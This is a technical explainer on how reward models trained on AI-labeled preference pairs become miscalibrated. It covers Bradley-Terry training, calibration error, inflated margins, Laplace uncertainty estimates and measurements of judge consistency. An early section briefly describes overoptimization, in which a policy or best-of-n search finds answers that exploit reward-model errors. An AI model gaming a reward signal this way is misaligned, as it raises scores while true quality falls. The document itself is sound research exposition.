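# Uncertainty and Calibration in Reward Models Trained on AI-Generated Preference Labels

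## Reward models, AI-generated labels and the meaning of calibration

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, meant to track how much people would like that response compared with other responses to the same prompt. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models to choose among a model's answers and to train it to give better ones. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well.

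In many projects, another AI system now makes the comparisons instead of people. Its labels cost far less and tend to vary less when the same comparison is repeated. However, variation in the labels is the main way a reward model can learn how uncertain its predictions should be.

### Training on pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of preference data from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The pairwise data used to train a reward model contain only the prompt, the two answers and which one was preferred. They omit how much better the preferred answer was, even when the original dataset also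 includes ratings, and they cannot show whether a second person would have made the same choice.

To get from wins to scores, most work in the field assumes the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For a prompt x and two responses A and B,

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between the two rewards is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% probability that A is preferred, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%. So although a reward model outputs only scores, those scores imply a probability for every pair.

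Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices likely. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

averaged over the dataset. This is the binary cross-entropy loss. With natural logarithms, a pair that the model ranks correctly with a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, a tie adds 0.69, and a pair that it ranks the wrong way round by 2 adds 2.13. That version assumes hard labels, which record only the winner. A soft label records a probability q that A wins, and the loss becomes −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), with m the margin of A over B. It is lowest where σ(m) equals q. With a hard label there is no such resting point, and the loss on a pair keeps falling as its margin grows. In practice the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

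The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no predicted preference. This complicates measuring uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models whose disagreement serves as the estimate. Two members can agree about every pair while their raw scores differ by a constant, which looks like disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, therefore includes a term in the ensemble loss that pulls rewards toward zero.

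### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name "policy", learns to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

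where y is an answer from the policy π, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually the language model as it stood before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference, and τ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of answers. Far from them its scores may be badly wrong, and a search for high scores tends to find the places where they are wrong in the upward direction. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, the result is overoptimization. Best-of-n has the same weakness: Liu and colleagues note that a larger n makes it easier to find an answer that exploits an error in the reward model.

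A common remedy for answers that the reward model overrates is to replace the reward r with r − λs, where s estimates the reward's uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. If s is too small for those answers, the penalty λs does not lower their rewards enough.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward with the policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference model, so most of the questions about labels still apply.

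### Three kinds of AI label

A labeler is the person or AI system that decides which response is better. Developers get labels from an AI labeler in three ways.

In a **prompted verdict**, a language model reads the prompt and both answers and names the better one. An influential early example is Anthropic's 2022 method, Constitutional AI, in which the evaluating model works from a written list of principles. In a more recent pipeline, described in *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen-3-32B for 32 verdicts on each pair, with the two answers in random order, and took the majority winner as the label. The voting evens out random errors and any preference for whichever answer comes first, but it discards the vote margin, so a pair that splits 17 to 15 receives the same hard label as one that splits 32 to 0.

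**Token probabilities.** The developer words the prompt so that the labeler's next token should be "A" or "B", and reads off the probability of each. If "A" has probability 0.56 and "B" has 0.14, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing by their sum gives a soft label of 0.8 for A. This is the labeler's probability of outputting "A" rather than "B". Whether people would choose A eight times in ten is a separate, empirical question.

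An existing, larger reward model can label a pair of answers by scoring both and choosing the one with the higher score. The developer can keep this hard label, turn the score margin into a soft label with the sigmoid function, or draw a winner at random with that probability. This control over the noise makes the method popular in experiments, where a large "gold" reward model stands in for true preference. Outside such experiments, the method is often used to audit existing labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, ran a reward model over five widely used open preference datasets. In four of them, its scores agreed with the recorded winner on only 70 to 80% of pairs. This shows that switching labelers changes a good share of the labels, but not which labeler was wrong.

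It is hard to know how much of today's preference data comes from AI labelers because, as Djuhera and colleagues point out, most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs. In open research, AI labeling is common. UltraFeedback, one of the five datasets Djuhera and colleagues study, has GPT-4-based annotations, and *RewardUQ* uses it as the main training set for its comparison. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of a chapter in Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, says that many pipelines get most of their labels from AI and reserve people for hard or sensitive cases. Lambert is more guarded in his lecture slides, where he calls the picture for preference data "mixed" because academic work finds AI labels comparable to human ones, while frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive asset.

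Some large published percentages measure how much of the data contains text written by language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, reports that over 99% of its samples contain prompts or responses from language models, but this figure does not show who chose the preferred responses.

Cost explains the shift toward AI labels well enough. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a synthetic pair, including writing the answers, costs about one cent for helpfulness data and two cents for summaries, compared with $1.30 for a human-labeled pair. The human-label figure is rough, since they divided an earlier project's crowdworker bill by its number of samples, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

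### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the preferences. If people split 70 to 30 over which of two responses is better, no amount of data will make the next vote certain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data, and more data reduces it.

*RewardUQ* gives the standard way to separate them. Let p be the probability that a reward model assigns to A, and let p vary over the models that are plausible given the data. Then

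variance of the label = variance of p across models + average of p(1 − p).

The variance of p across ensemble members is epistemic uncertainty, and the average of their p(1 − p) values is aleatoric uncertainty. If four members all put p at 0.7, the label's variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and all of it is aleatoric because the members agree. If two members put p at 0.95 and two at 0.45, the mean is still 0.7 and the total variance is still 0.21, but 0.0625 of it is now epistemic. Reporting only the mean prediction would hide this difference.

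In the plain Bradley-Terry model, each reward is a fixed number, and all the aleatoric uncertainty comes from the random draw of the preference label. Some researchers instead give each reward its own variance, which moves the predicted probability toward 0.5 as the variance grows.

When an AI labels preference data, aleatoric uncertainty could refer to variation in the AI's own labels or in the preferences of the people it stands in for. A labeler that always returns the same verdict on a pair produces no label noise, meaning random variation in the label the pair would get if someone labeled it again. The people may still disagree about the pair, and the verdict may also be wrong about their preferences. Such a mistake is labeler error, a systematic difference that repeated labeling does not average out. Manning offers the rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low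 bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. The rule is crude but identifies the problem, which is that a consistent bias leaves no trace in the training data, whereas noise produces labels that contradict each other.

### Calibration, with a worked example

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: among all the pairs to which it gives a 70% chance that A wins, A wins 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. One sorts the predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

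ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

The ten invented predictions below show the arithmetic. An AI labeler and a person have each judged every pair.

| Pair | Predicted probability that A wins | AI labeler's choice | Person's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.58 | A | A |
| 3 | 0.60 | A | B |
| 4 | 0.62 | B | B |
| 5 | 0.65 | A | A |
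| 6 | 0.86 | A | A |
| 7 | 0.88 | A | B |
| 8 | 0.90 | A | A |
| 9 | 0.92 | A | B |
| 10 | 0.94 | A | A |

Pairs 1 to 5 form a bin with an average prediction of 0.60, and pairs 6 to 10 a bin with an average of 0.90. Against the AI labeler, A wins 3 of 5 in the lower bin (a gap of 0) and 5 of 5 in the upper bin (a gap of 0.10). The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, which most people would call good. Against the person, A wins 2 of 5 and 3 of 5. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.30, and the ECE is 0.25. The predictions are the same ten numbers in both calculations. (Ten pairs are far too few for a real estimate, since one changed vote moves a bin's frequency by 0.2.)

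Preference datasets usually store the winner first, so if ECE is calculated on pairs in their stored order, the first answer wins 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, so that a prediction of 0.9 for A over B also counts as 0.1 for B over A. With this method, however, a useless model that gives 0.5 to every pair has an ECE of exactly zero, so a low ECE means little unless the model's accuracy is also reported.

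### Calibrated to whom?

The two results from the table, 0.05 and 0.25, are both correct, but they measure different things. Liu and colleagues describe learning from AI feedback as replacing the human comparison probability, P_human(A beats B), with a proxy, P_AI(A beats B). A reward model can therefore be well calibrated to P_AI but badly calibrated to P_human.

In the best case, a reward model reproduces P_AI exactly. Its ECE against the labeler is then zero, and its ECE against people equals the labeler's. If the labeler is overconfident, the reward model is overconfident to the same degree. More labels from the same source will not correct this. They reduce the epistemic uncertainty about P_AI, but P_AI itself may differ from human preferences. A test on held-out AI labels will not reveal the gap either, because those labels share the bias.

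Measuring a reward model's calibration against human preferences requires human judgments, ideally on the same pairs that the AI labeled. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a set of 155,577 pairs with human votes from the Arena preference datasets, and a copy in which an AI judge's labels replace the votes. The two sets were built to study how to weight training data, but a researcher could use any dataset with both kinds of label to compute one reward model's calibration error against human votes and against AI labels.

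Whether a reward model is calibrated to "people" depends on which people are meant. PRISM alone covers 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and a reward model calibrated to the whole pool could be miscalibrated for many groups within it. A single vote per pair is enough to estimate ECE, because the frequencies are calculated over whole bins, but it cannot show how evenly people split on any one pair.

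### Confidence that a chatbot puts into words

The phrase "reward calibration" is also used in research on how confident chatbots say they are in their own answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked chatbots to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering a question, and found that the ratings from models trained with RLHF clustered near the top of the scale. To find out why, they had reward models score two copies of the same answer, one with a random high confidence rating (7 to 10) and the other with a low rating (0 to 3). The reward models consistently favored the copy with the high rating, even when the answer was bad.

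Their main remedy is to fine-tune the reward model so that high stated confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one. With Llama3-8B, this cut the chatbot's ECE on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points. This ECE uses the formula above, but the prediction is the confidence the chatbot states, and the outcome is whether its answer is correct. Even if the fine-tuning worked perfectly, the reward model could still assign a 99% probability that one answer is preferred when people are evenly split between the two.

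## Theory: how noise-free labels distort probabilities and variances

Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the sigmoid of the reward margin should then equal 0.7, so the margin should be logit(0.7) = log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If an AI judge labels the pair instead and picks A every time, its labels match the majority preference and would count as correct in a simple accuracy check. But a reward model trained on these labels can still end up with a margin far above 0.85, by an amount that depends on the training settings rather than on people's preferences.

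### Why the best-fitting margin is infinite

Let q be the share of labels that pick A, and m the margin of A over B. The slope of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to m is σ(m) − q. While σ(m) is below q, the slope is negative, and training raises the margin until σ(m) equals q. With 70 votes out of 100 for A, this happens at a margin of 0.85. With 100 out of 100, the slope is σ(m) − 1, which is negative at every finite margin, so a larger margin always fits better. The slope does get weaker as the margin grows, from −0.5 at a margin of 0 to −0.3 at 0.85 and −0.007 at 5.

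Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, made this argument about DPO and followed it through to the policy. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, weighted by τ, gives the two answers the odds

π(B) / π(A) = [π_ref(B) / π_ref(A)] × e^(−m/τ).

With τ = 1 and a reference policy that writes both answers equally often, a margin of 0.85 leaves B with 30% of the probability, and a margin of 5 leaves it with 0.7%. An infinite margin leaves it with none, whatever the value of τ. The penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference therefore has less effect as the preferences approach certainty.

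This can happen even when preferences are noisy, because a small sample of votes can be unanimous. If the true probability of preferring A is 0.8, three independent votes all go to A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A single vote is always unanimous, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that this is the normal case in reward modeling, where each response is typically compared with only one other response, and only once. In the public chatbot arenas, by contrast, where the Bradley-Terry model ranks whole language models, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model.

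Human datasets also consist almost entirely of hard labels on pairs labeled only once, but they avoid the same problem because the reward model uses the same parameters for every pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = η·φ, then training is a logistic regression on the feature differences between the two answers, as Liu and colleagues note. If some η ranks every training pair correctly, doubling η doubles every margin and lowers every term of the loss, so no finite η minimizes the loss. If similar pairs carry opposite labels, no η ranks them all correctly, and beyond some point scaling η up raises the loss on the wrongly ranked pairs more than it lowers the loss on the others.

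People who split 70 to 30 over a kind of pair supply those contradictions. A judge that follows a steady rule does not, provided the reward model can represent the rule. (If the rule is too complicated for the reward model, the labels look contradictory to it and the margins stay finite. And a large network trained for long enough can memorize even the contradictions.)

In practice, something always keeps the margin finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that regularization leaves reward models underfitted, and they think this is why standard RLHF is more robust than DPO, which has no separate reward model to underfit. They name early stopping as another limit on the margin. However, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) say explicitly in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that the problem of an infinite optimum applies to reward modeling as well as DPO, since a target probability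 of 1 requires an infinite reward difference.

If gradient descent directly adjusts a single margin, starting from 0, the size of the margin depends on training time, defined here as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The margin reaches 2.2 after 10 units of time, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000, which imply probabilities of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. This growth is logarithmic, so the training curve looks as if it has converged even though the margin is still growing.

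With a penalty of (κ/2)m² added to the loss, the margin settles where σ(−m) = κm. The margin is 1.6 for κ = 0.1 (a predicted probability of 84%), 3.4 for κ = 0.01 (97%), and 5.2 for κ = 0.001 (99.5%). Setting κ ≈ 0.087 would give the correct 0.85, but it would also give 0.85 to a pair on which people split 95 to 5, where the margin should be 2.9, because the judge labels both pairs identically. Tuning the penalty on held-out data doesn't solve this if the held-out labels come from the same judge. *RewardUQ*, for example, screens its settings by calibration error on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which favors settings that match the GPT-4-based labels.

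Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error, so that the policy's log-ratio between winner and loser has a finite target of 1/(2τ). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair gets the same target, which makes the training signal too strong for pairs that are nearly tied and too weak for pairs that are far apart. If 70 of 100 labels favor A, the squared error is smallest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the target, and if all 100 do, it is smallest at the full target. The consistent judge therefore inflates the result by a factor of 2.5, whereas under the logarithmic loss the inflation has no limit. A finite target doesn't guarantee a good model, however. When Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, IPO scored 6.50 out of 10 on a chat benchmark graded by GPT-4, against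 7.40 for DPO and 6.84 for the model before preference training.

Kim and colleagues prefer soft targets, which they compute by multiplying the gap between the labeler's ratings of the two answers by a constant γ and taking the sigmoid. The margin is then finite and differs from pair to pair, but it depends on γ. A rating gap of 2 means a 73% preference if γ is 0.5 and 88% if γ is 1. Kim and colleagues choose γ by validation accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. Label smoothing and clamping also produce finite targets, but they have constants to set too.

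### What the randomness in the Bradley-Terry model stands for

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that every response has a fixed true utility r, and that each annotator judges it by that utility plus a personal bias. These sums fully determine an annotator's choice, so the same annotator would choose the same way again. All the randomness comes from drawing the annotator from a population. If the difference between an annotator's biases for responses A and B follows a standard logistic distribution, the probability that a random annotator picks A is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). A 70% preference then means that 70% of annotators would choose A.

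A single AI judge labels each pair deterministically. It picks A whenever the true margin plus its own bias difference is above zero, so the probability of "A" is either 1 or 0. The effect on a reward model depends on how the judge's biases vary from one pair to the next.

Suppose the judge's bias difference were drawn independently from a logistic distribution for each pair and then fixed, so that the judge always gave the same pair the same label. On pairs where people split 70 to 30, the judge would side with the minority 30% of the time. Its labels would be statistically indistinguishable from a dataset with one random person's vote per pair, so a reward model fitted to them would be calibrated to people. Real biases are unlikely to be this random. If the judge favors long answers, for example, its bias depends on length, and the reward model can learn that bias as part of the reward.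 Perfect repeatability is therefore harmful only when the judge is also consistent across similar pairs where people are not.

Liu and colleagues use a rationality parameter β to describe labelers between a random person and a perfectly steady rule. A labeler with parameter β picks A with probability σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]), so a larger β means choices that follow the underlying reward more closely. Because the reward model is trained only on the labels, the margin it learns is β times the true one. For β = 5, the pair with a true margin of 0.85 gets a learned margin of 4.2, and a 70% preference becomes 99%. The learned margins stay finite and the ranking of answers is perfect, but the scale of the reward now depends on how decisive the labeler is. Soft labels taken from such a judge's token probabilities would be inflated in the same way.

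### What large margins do to the reported variance

So far the distortion concerns the predicted probability. Epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from limited data, behaves less intuitively.

A common way to estimate it is the Bayesian linear head, one of the methods that *RewardUQ* compares. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers z, the embedding, and the reward is θ·z. Before training, the weights θ have a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/κ. The exact posterior has no simple form, so the method uses a Laplace approximation: a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting θ, whose width depends on how sharply the loss curves there. The curvature is given by the Hessian matrix

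H = Σ w · (z_winner − z_loser)(z_winner − z_loser)ᵀ + κI, with w = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)),

and the reported standard deviation of a response's reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The sum runs over the training pairs. The weight w is the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's margin, σ′(m), and it is also the variance of the pair's label under the model. It peaks at 0.25 for an even contest and falls to about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Liu and colleagues find the same factor in the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation narrows an estimate, and conclude that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little. If the model already gives A a 99% chance, another win for A hardly moves anything.

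The table shows this for the simplest case, in which 1,000 comparisons all bear on one margin and the prior standard deviation is 1.

| Margin | Implied probability | Weight per comparison | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.21 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.98 |

At a margin of 10, a thousand comparisons reduce the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.98, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior. This result follows from the formula rather than from an experiment. It means that the weighted Laplace method gives more uncertainty on the scale of rewards when labels are noise-free, contrary to the expectation that such labels make a reward model understate its uncertainty.

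An interval that is wider in reward units can be narrower in probability. The margins in the table are given, but they can also be fitted using the same prior. If 700 of the 1,000 labels favor A, the fitted margin is 0.84 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the 95% interval corresponds to preference probabilities from 67% to 73%. If all 1,000 labels favor A, the fitted margin is 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.40. The 95% interval is then almost six times as wide in reward units, but it covers only probabilities from 98.9% to 99.8%, far above the true 70%.

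More labels from the judge make little difference to the width. With 10,000 of them, the margin climbs to 7.2 and the standard deviation is still 0.35, whereas 10,000 human votes would bring it down to 0.02. The best fit balances the pull of the data against the pull of the prior, so the weights of all the comparisons add up to only about κm, and m grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. Textbook confidence intervals don't help either. Liu and colleagues justify them by citing the result that the estimate is approximately normal around the true parameter, with variance given by the inverse Fisher information, but that result requires the true parameter to be finite.

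Inflated probabilities also cause a problem when the model is used to choose which pairs to show to people. Selection rules based on Fisher information favor pairs with a predicted probability near 50%. If the model has inflated a 70% preference to 99%, the rule gives that pair low priority, so it tends to skip the pairs that would expose the inflation.

All of this assumes the weights w are in the formula. Often they aren't. They depend on the current θ, so whenever the model changes, the whole sum has to be computed again, which is expensive when labels arrive in batches. *RewardUQ* therefore follows earlier work on active learning and leaves the weights out:

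H = Σ (z_winner − z_loser)(z_winner − z_loser)ᵀ + κI.

The calculation no longer depends on the labels. Swapping the winner and the loser changes the sign of both factors in each term, so their product stays the same. Replacing every AI label with a coin toss would not change the reported standard deviations. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.032 in every row of the table, which is half the weighted value at a margin of 0 and about a thirtieth of it at a margin of 10.

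The unweighted formula measures how well the training pairs cover the region of the embedding space where the new response lies. This helps identify unfamiliar responses, but it doesn't show whether the labels were noisy, consistent or wrong. *RewardUQ* multiplies the standard deviation by an adjustable constant to get its confidence bounds, so a larger constant widens them all. Labels can still indirectly affect the standard deviation if the embeddings come from a model already trained on preferences, as in some of *RewardUQ*'s runs.

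Other methods have no such closed formula. The disagreement among members of an ensemble trained on the same hard labels must be measured experimentally. A model that learns a separate variance for each reward is unlikely to learn a large one from hard labels, because extra variance pulls the prediction toward 50% and raises the loss on every pair the model ranks correctly.

### The opposite warning from image classification

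Researchers studying image classifiers have made a seemingly contrary claim, that standard methods assume too much noise when labels are clean and therefore produce posteriors that are too wide. The claim grew out of a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single best setting. These networks tend to predict better when researchers sharpen that distribution by raising it to a power 1/T, with a "temperature" T below 1. If the model's assumptions were right, the unsharpened posterior should predict best.

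Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes cold posteriors to the way people build image datasets. In his simplified model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If each person picks the class "cat" with probability p, the chance that all S do is p^S. The dataset records one label, and the usual loss treats it as one person's label. The correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 1/S.

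He tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using 10,000 images that about 50 people each had relabeled. Everyone agreed on almost half the images. Sharpening helped a lot when he trained on the single official label, but most of the benefit disappeared when he trained on all the individual labels. Adding random errors to the labels also removed the benefit and eventually reversed it. On photographs of galaxies sorted by volunteers, lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about 3 for the galaxies the volunteers agreed on most, but by only about 20% for a random selection.

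Aitchison notes that sharpening may also compensate for other faults, such as inaccurate sampling of the posterior. A follow-up, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), repeated some of the CIFAR-10 experiments and found that the best weight on the likelihood did not equal the number of labelers, so curation is not the whole explanation.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how confident a standard classifier should be about an image it was trained on. If all probabilities for the C classes are equally plausible beforehand, seeing one label raises the expected probability of that class to 2/(C + 1). With 100 classes that is about 2%, far too low for a carefully checked label. A temperature of 0.01 raises it to 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues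 note that real networks don't start from such an even prior, so these numbers are only a guide. On CIFAR-10, they got the best accuracy from the standard likelihood at a temperature of 0.001. An alternative model that assumes almost noise-free labels did about as well without sharpening.

A preference pair has two classes, so one hard label would give 2/3. The pipeline of Banerjee and colleagues collects 32 verdicts per pair from one language model. If all 32 favor A, counting them separately gives (1 + 32)/(2 + 32), or 97%, which would make the standard loss, which uses only one label, appear far too conservative.

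The 97% is a reasonable estimate of the labeler's behavior, because the 33rd verdict will very probably be "A" too, but it is weak evidence of how many people prefer A. The two warnings no longer conflict once the reference for each is specified. In the example with 1,000 unanimous labels, the reward model gives A a probability of 99.5%. This is underconfident by half a percentage point relative to a judge that always picks A, and overconfident by 29.5 points relative to people who pick A 70% of the time. Sharpening the posterior would reduce the first error and increase the second.

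Image classifiers rarely face this choice because a photograph of a cat has a correct label, and agreement among careful people is strong evidence of it, so the labelers and the truth are practically the same reference. With preferences, the 70–30 split is itself the quantity that the Bradley-Terry probability is supposed to match, not an imperfect measurement of a hidden correct answer.

Aitchison's argument also relies on ambiguous images being discarded, but a majority vote keeps ambiguous pairs. When the verdicts split 17 to 15, the same counting rule gives the majority verdict a probability of 18/34, or 53%, so a sharpened hard label would badly misrepresent even the judge's verdicts.

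Kapoor and colleagues warn against a related mistake. Developers often enlarge an image dataset by adding altered copies of each picture, such as mirror images, with the original label. Treating these copies as independent observations understates the noise. If the alterations change nothing, K copies raise the likelihood to the power K without adding any information. Similarly, 32 verdicts from one model are separate observations of how that model votes, but they provide little more evidence about people than a single verdict would.

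### Splitting the error

The two references can be put into one equation. For a given pair, let m̂ be the reward model's margin, m_L the margin that would reproduce the labeler's choices, and m_P the margin that would reproduce people's. Then

m̂ − m_P = (m̂ − m_L) + (m_L − m_P).

The first bracket is the estimation error, which shrinks as labels accumulate. Laplace posteriors and similar methods are designed to measure it. The second bracket is the labeler error, which stays the same however many labels the labeler produces. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. Both m_P and the labeler error depend on which people are the target. Liu and colleagues regard this choice as the central statistical problem with varied human feedback.

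A numerical example shows how much the second bracket can matter. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each comparison return a noisy measurement of the margin instead of a verdict. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 comparisons. Their average has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, and that is what the reward model reports. Now let the labeler have an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 that is common to all 100 comparisons. This is not a wild assumption. An error of 0.5 in either direction would move a 70% preference to 59% or 79%. The true standard deviation of the estimate around m_P is

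√(0.1² + 0.5²) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51.

The nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.1 = 0.196 on each side of the estimate. This is 0.38 true standard deviations, so the interval contains m_P about 30% of the time.

Collecting more labels makes this worse, because the interval keeps shrinking around a value that is off by the same amount.

| Comparisons | Reported standard deviation | True standard deviation | Coverage of the nominal 95% interval |
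|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.50 | 3% |

Less noise has the same effect as more data. If the labeler's noise falls from 1 to 0.1, then 100 comparisons give a reported standard deviation of 0.01 and the coverage drops to 3%, as in the last row. The estimate itself has become slightly better. Only the claim about its accuracy has become worse. This is how a low-noise labeler leads to a variance estimate that is too small, in any method that derives the variance from the scatter of the labels. (The weighted Laplace formula for binary labels reacts the other way in reward units, as shown above, but it misses the second bracket just the same.)

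If each comparison instead came from a different judge with its own error, each would have a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the errors would average out. The average of five such comparisons would have a variance of 0.25, about the same as the 0.26 from 100 comparisons by the single judge. Even an unlimited number of comparisons from the single judge would be no more precise than five from separate judges.

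The repair is to include the common error in the variance. If b² is the variance of the labeler error, two measurements from the same labeler have covariance b² instead of 0, and the average of n of them has variance s²/n + b², where s² is the noise variance. With b = 0.5 the interval grows from ±0.2 to ±1.0, and its coverage returns to 95%. For the Bayesian linear head, the corresponding step is to assume that the labeler's weights differ from people's by a random vector δ with covariance matrix B. The variance of a response's reward then becomes

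zᵀH⁻¹z + zᵀBz.

Additional labels reduce the first term but do not change the second. B can be large in directions where developers distrust the labeler, such as answer length, and small elsewhere.

Averaging the predicted probability over the error in the margin corrects for errors that are as likely to be positive as negative. It does not undo the inflation caused by hard labels, which consistently make margins too large. At a margin of 5.2, averaging over an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probability only from 99.5% to 99.4%. Lowering it to 70% would require a standard deviation of nearly 10, and errors that large would make the reward model useless for every other pair too. The scale of the margins and the variance each need a separate correction.

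Both corrections need numbers that can't be estimated from the AI labels alone. The i-th repeated measurement of a pair is m_P + b_L + e_i, where b_L is the labeler error and e_i is the noise. Subtracting the average of all the repeats cancels m_P and b_L and leaves e_i minus the average noise, so the scatter among repeats estimates only s². In the linear model, labels on different pairs can't isolate the labeler error either, because they depend on people's weights η and the labeler's deviation δ only through the sum η + δ, and any split of that sum fits the data equally well. Without further evidence, B stays at the value the developer assumed at the start.

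Human votes on some of the same pairs would provide that evidence, because the gap between the votes and the labeler's choices contains b_L. A second AI labeler provides some of it, because the difference between the two labelers' choices contains the difference between their errors. If both labelers come from the same base model and favor long answers equally, that shared error cancels again.

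## Measurements of AI labelers: consistency, confidence and agreement with people

Lambert's textbook gives a rule of thumb that AI labels have low noise and high bias, but provides no figures for either. Most of the relevant measurements are of language models that judge chatbots for public leaderboards. These judges do the same job as labelers of training data, although the pairs they compare are often less evenly matched.

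### Repeating the comparison

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so a judge should return the same verdict on the same pair every time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this by running four judges ten times each on three benchmarks, with the chatbots' answers stored so that only the judging could vary. The flip rate is the share of run pairs that give different verdicts on an item, including changes from a win to a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, and 5.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flip rates of 5 to 10%.

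Ayyagari did not isolate the cause but suspects batching, in which the servers process many users' requests together. Rounding then depends on which requests share a batch, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have answered some repeated requests from a cache.

Ignoring ties, the noise in a judge's labels, measured as variance, is half the flip rate. If the judge picks A with probability p on each run, two runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the label's variance is p(1 − p). Gemini's flip rate of 4.9% means an average variance of about 0.025, compared with 0.21 for a pair on which people split 70 to 30.

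About seven in eight of Gemini's verdicts never changed in ten runs, so the average flip rate understates the noise in the rest. Their flip rate was about 40%, as expected from a judge that picks one side 72% of the time. On a minority of close comparisons, then, a judge's verdicts at temperature 0 can vary about as much as those of people who split 70 to 30.

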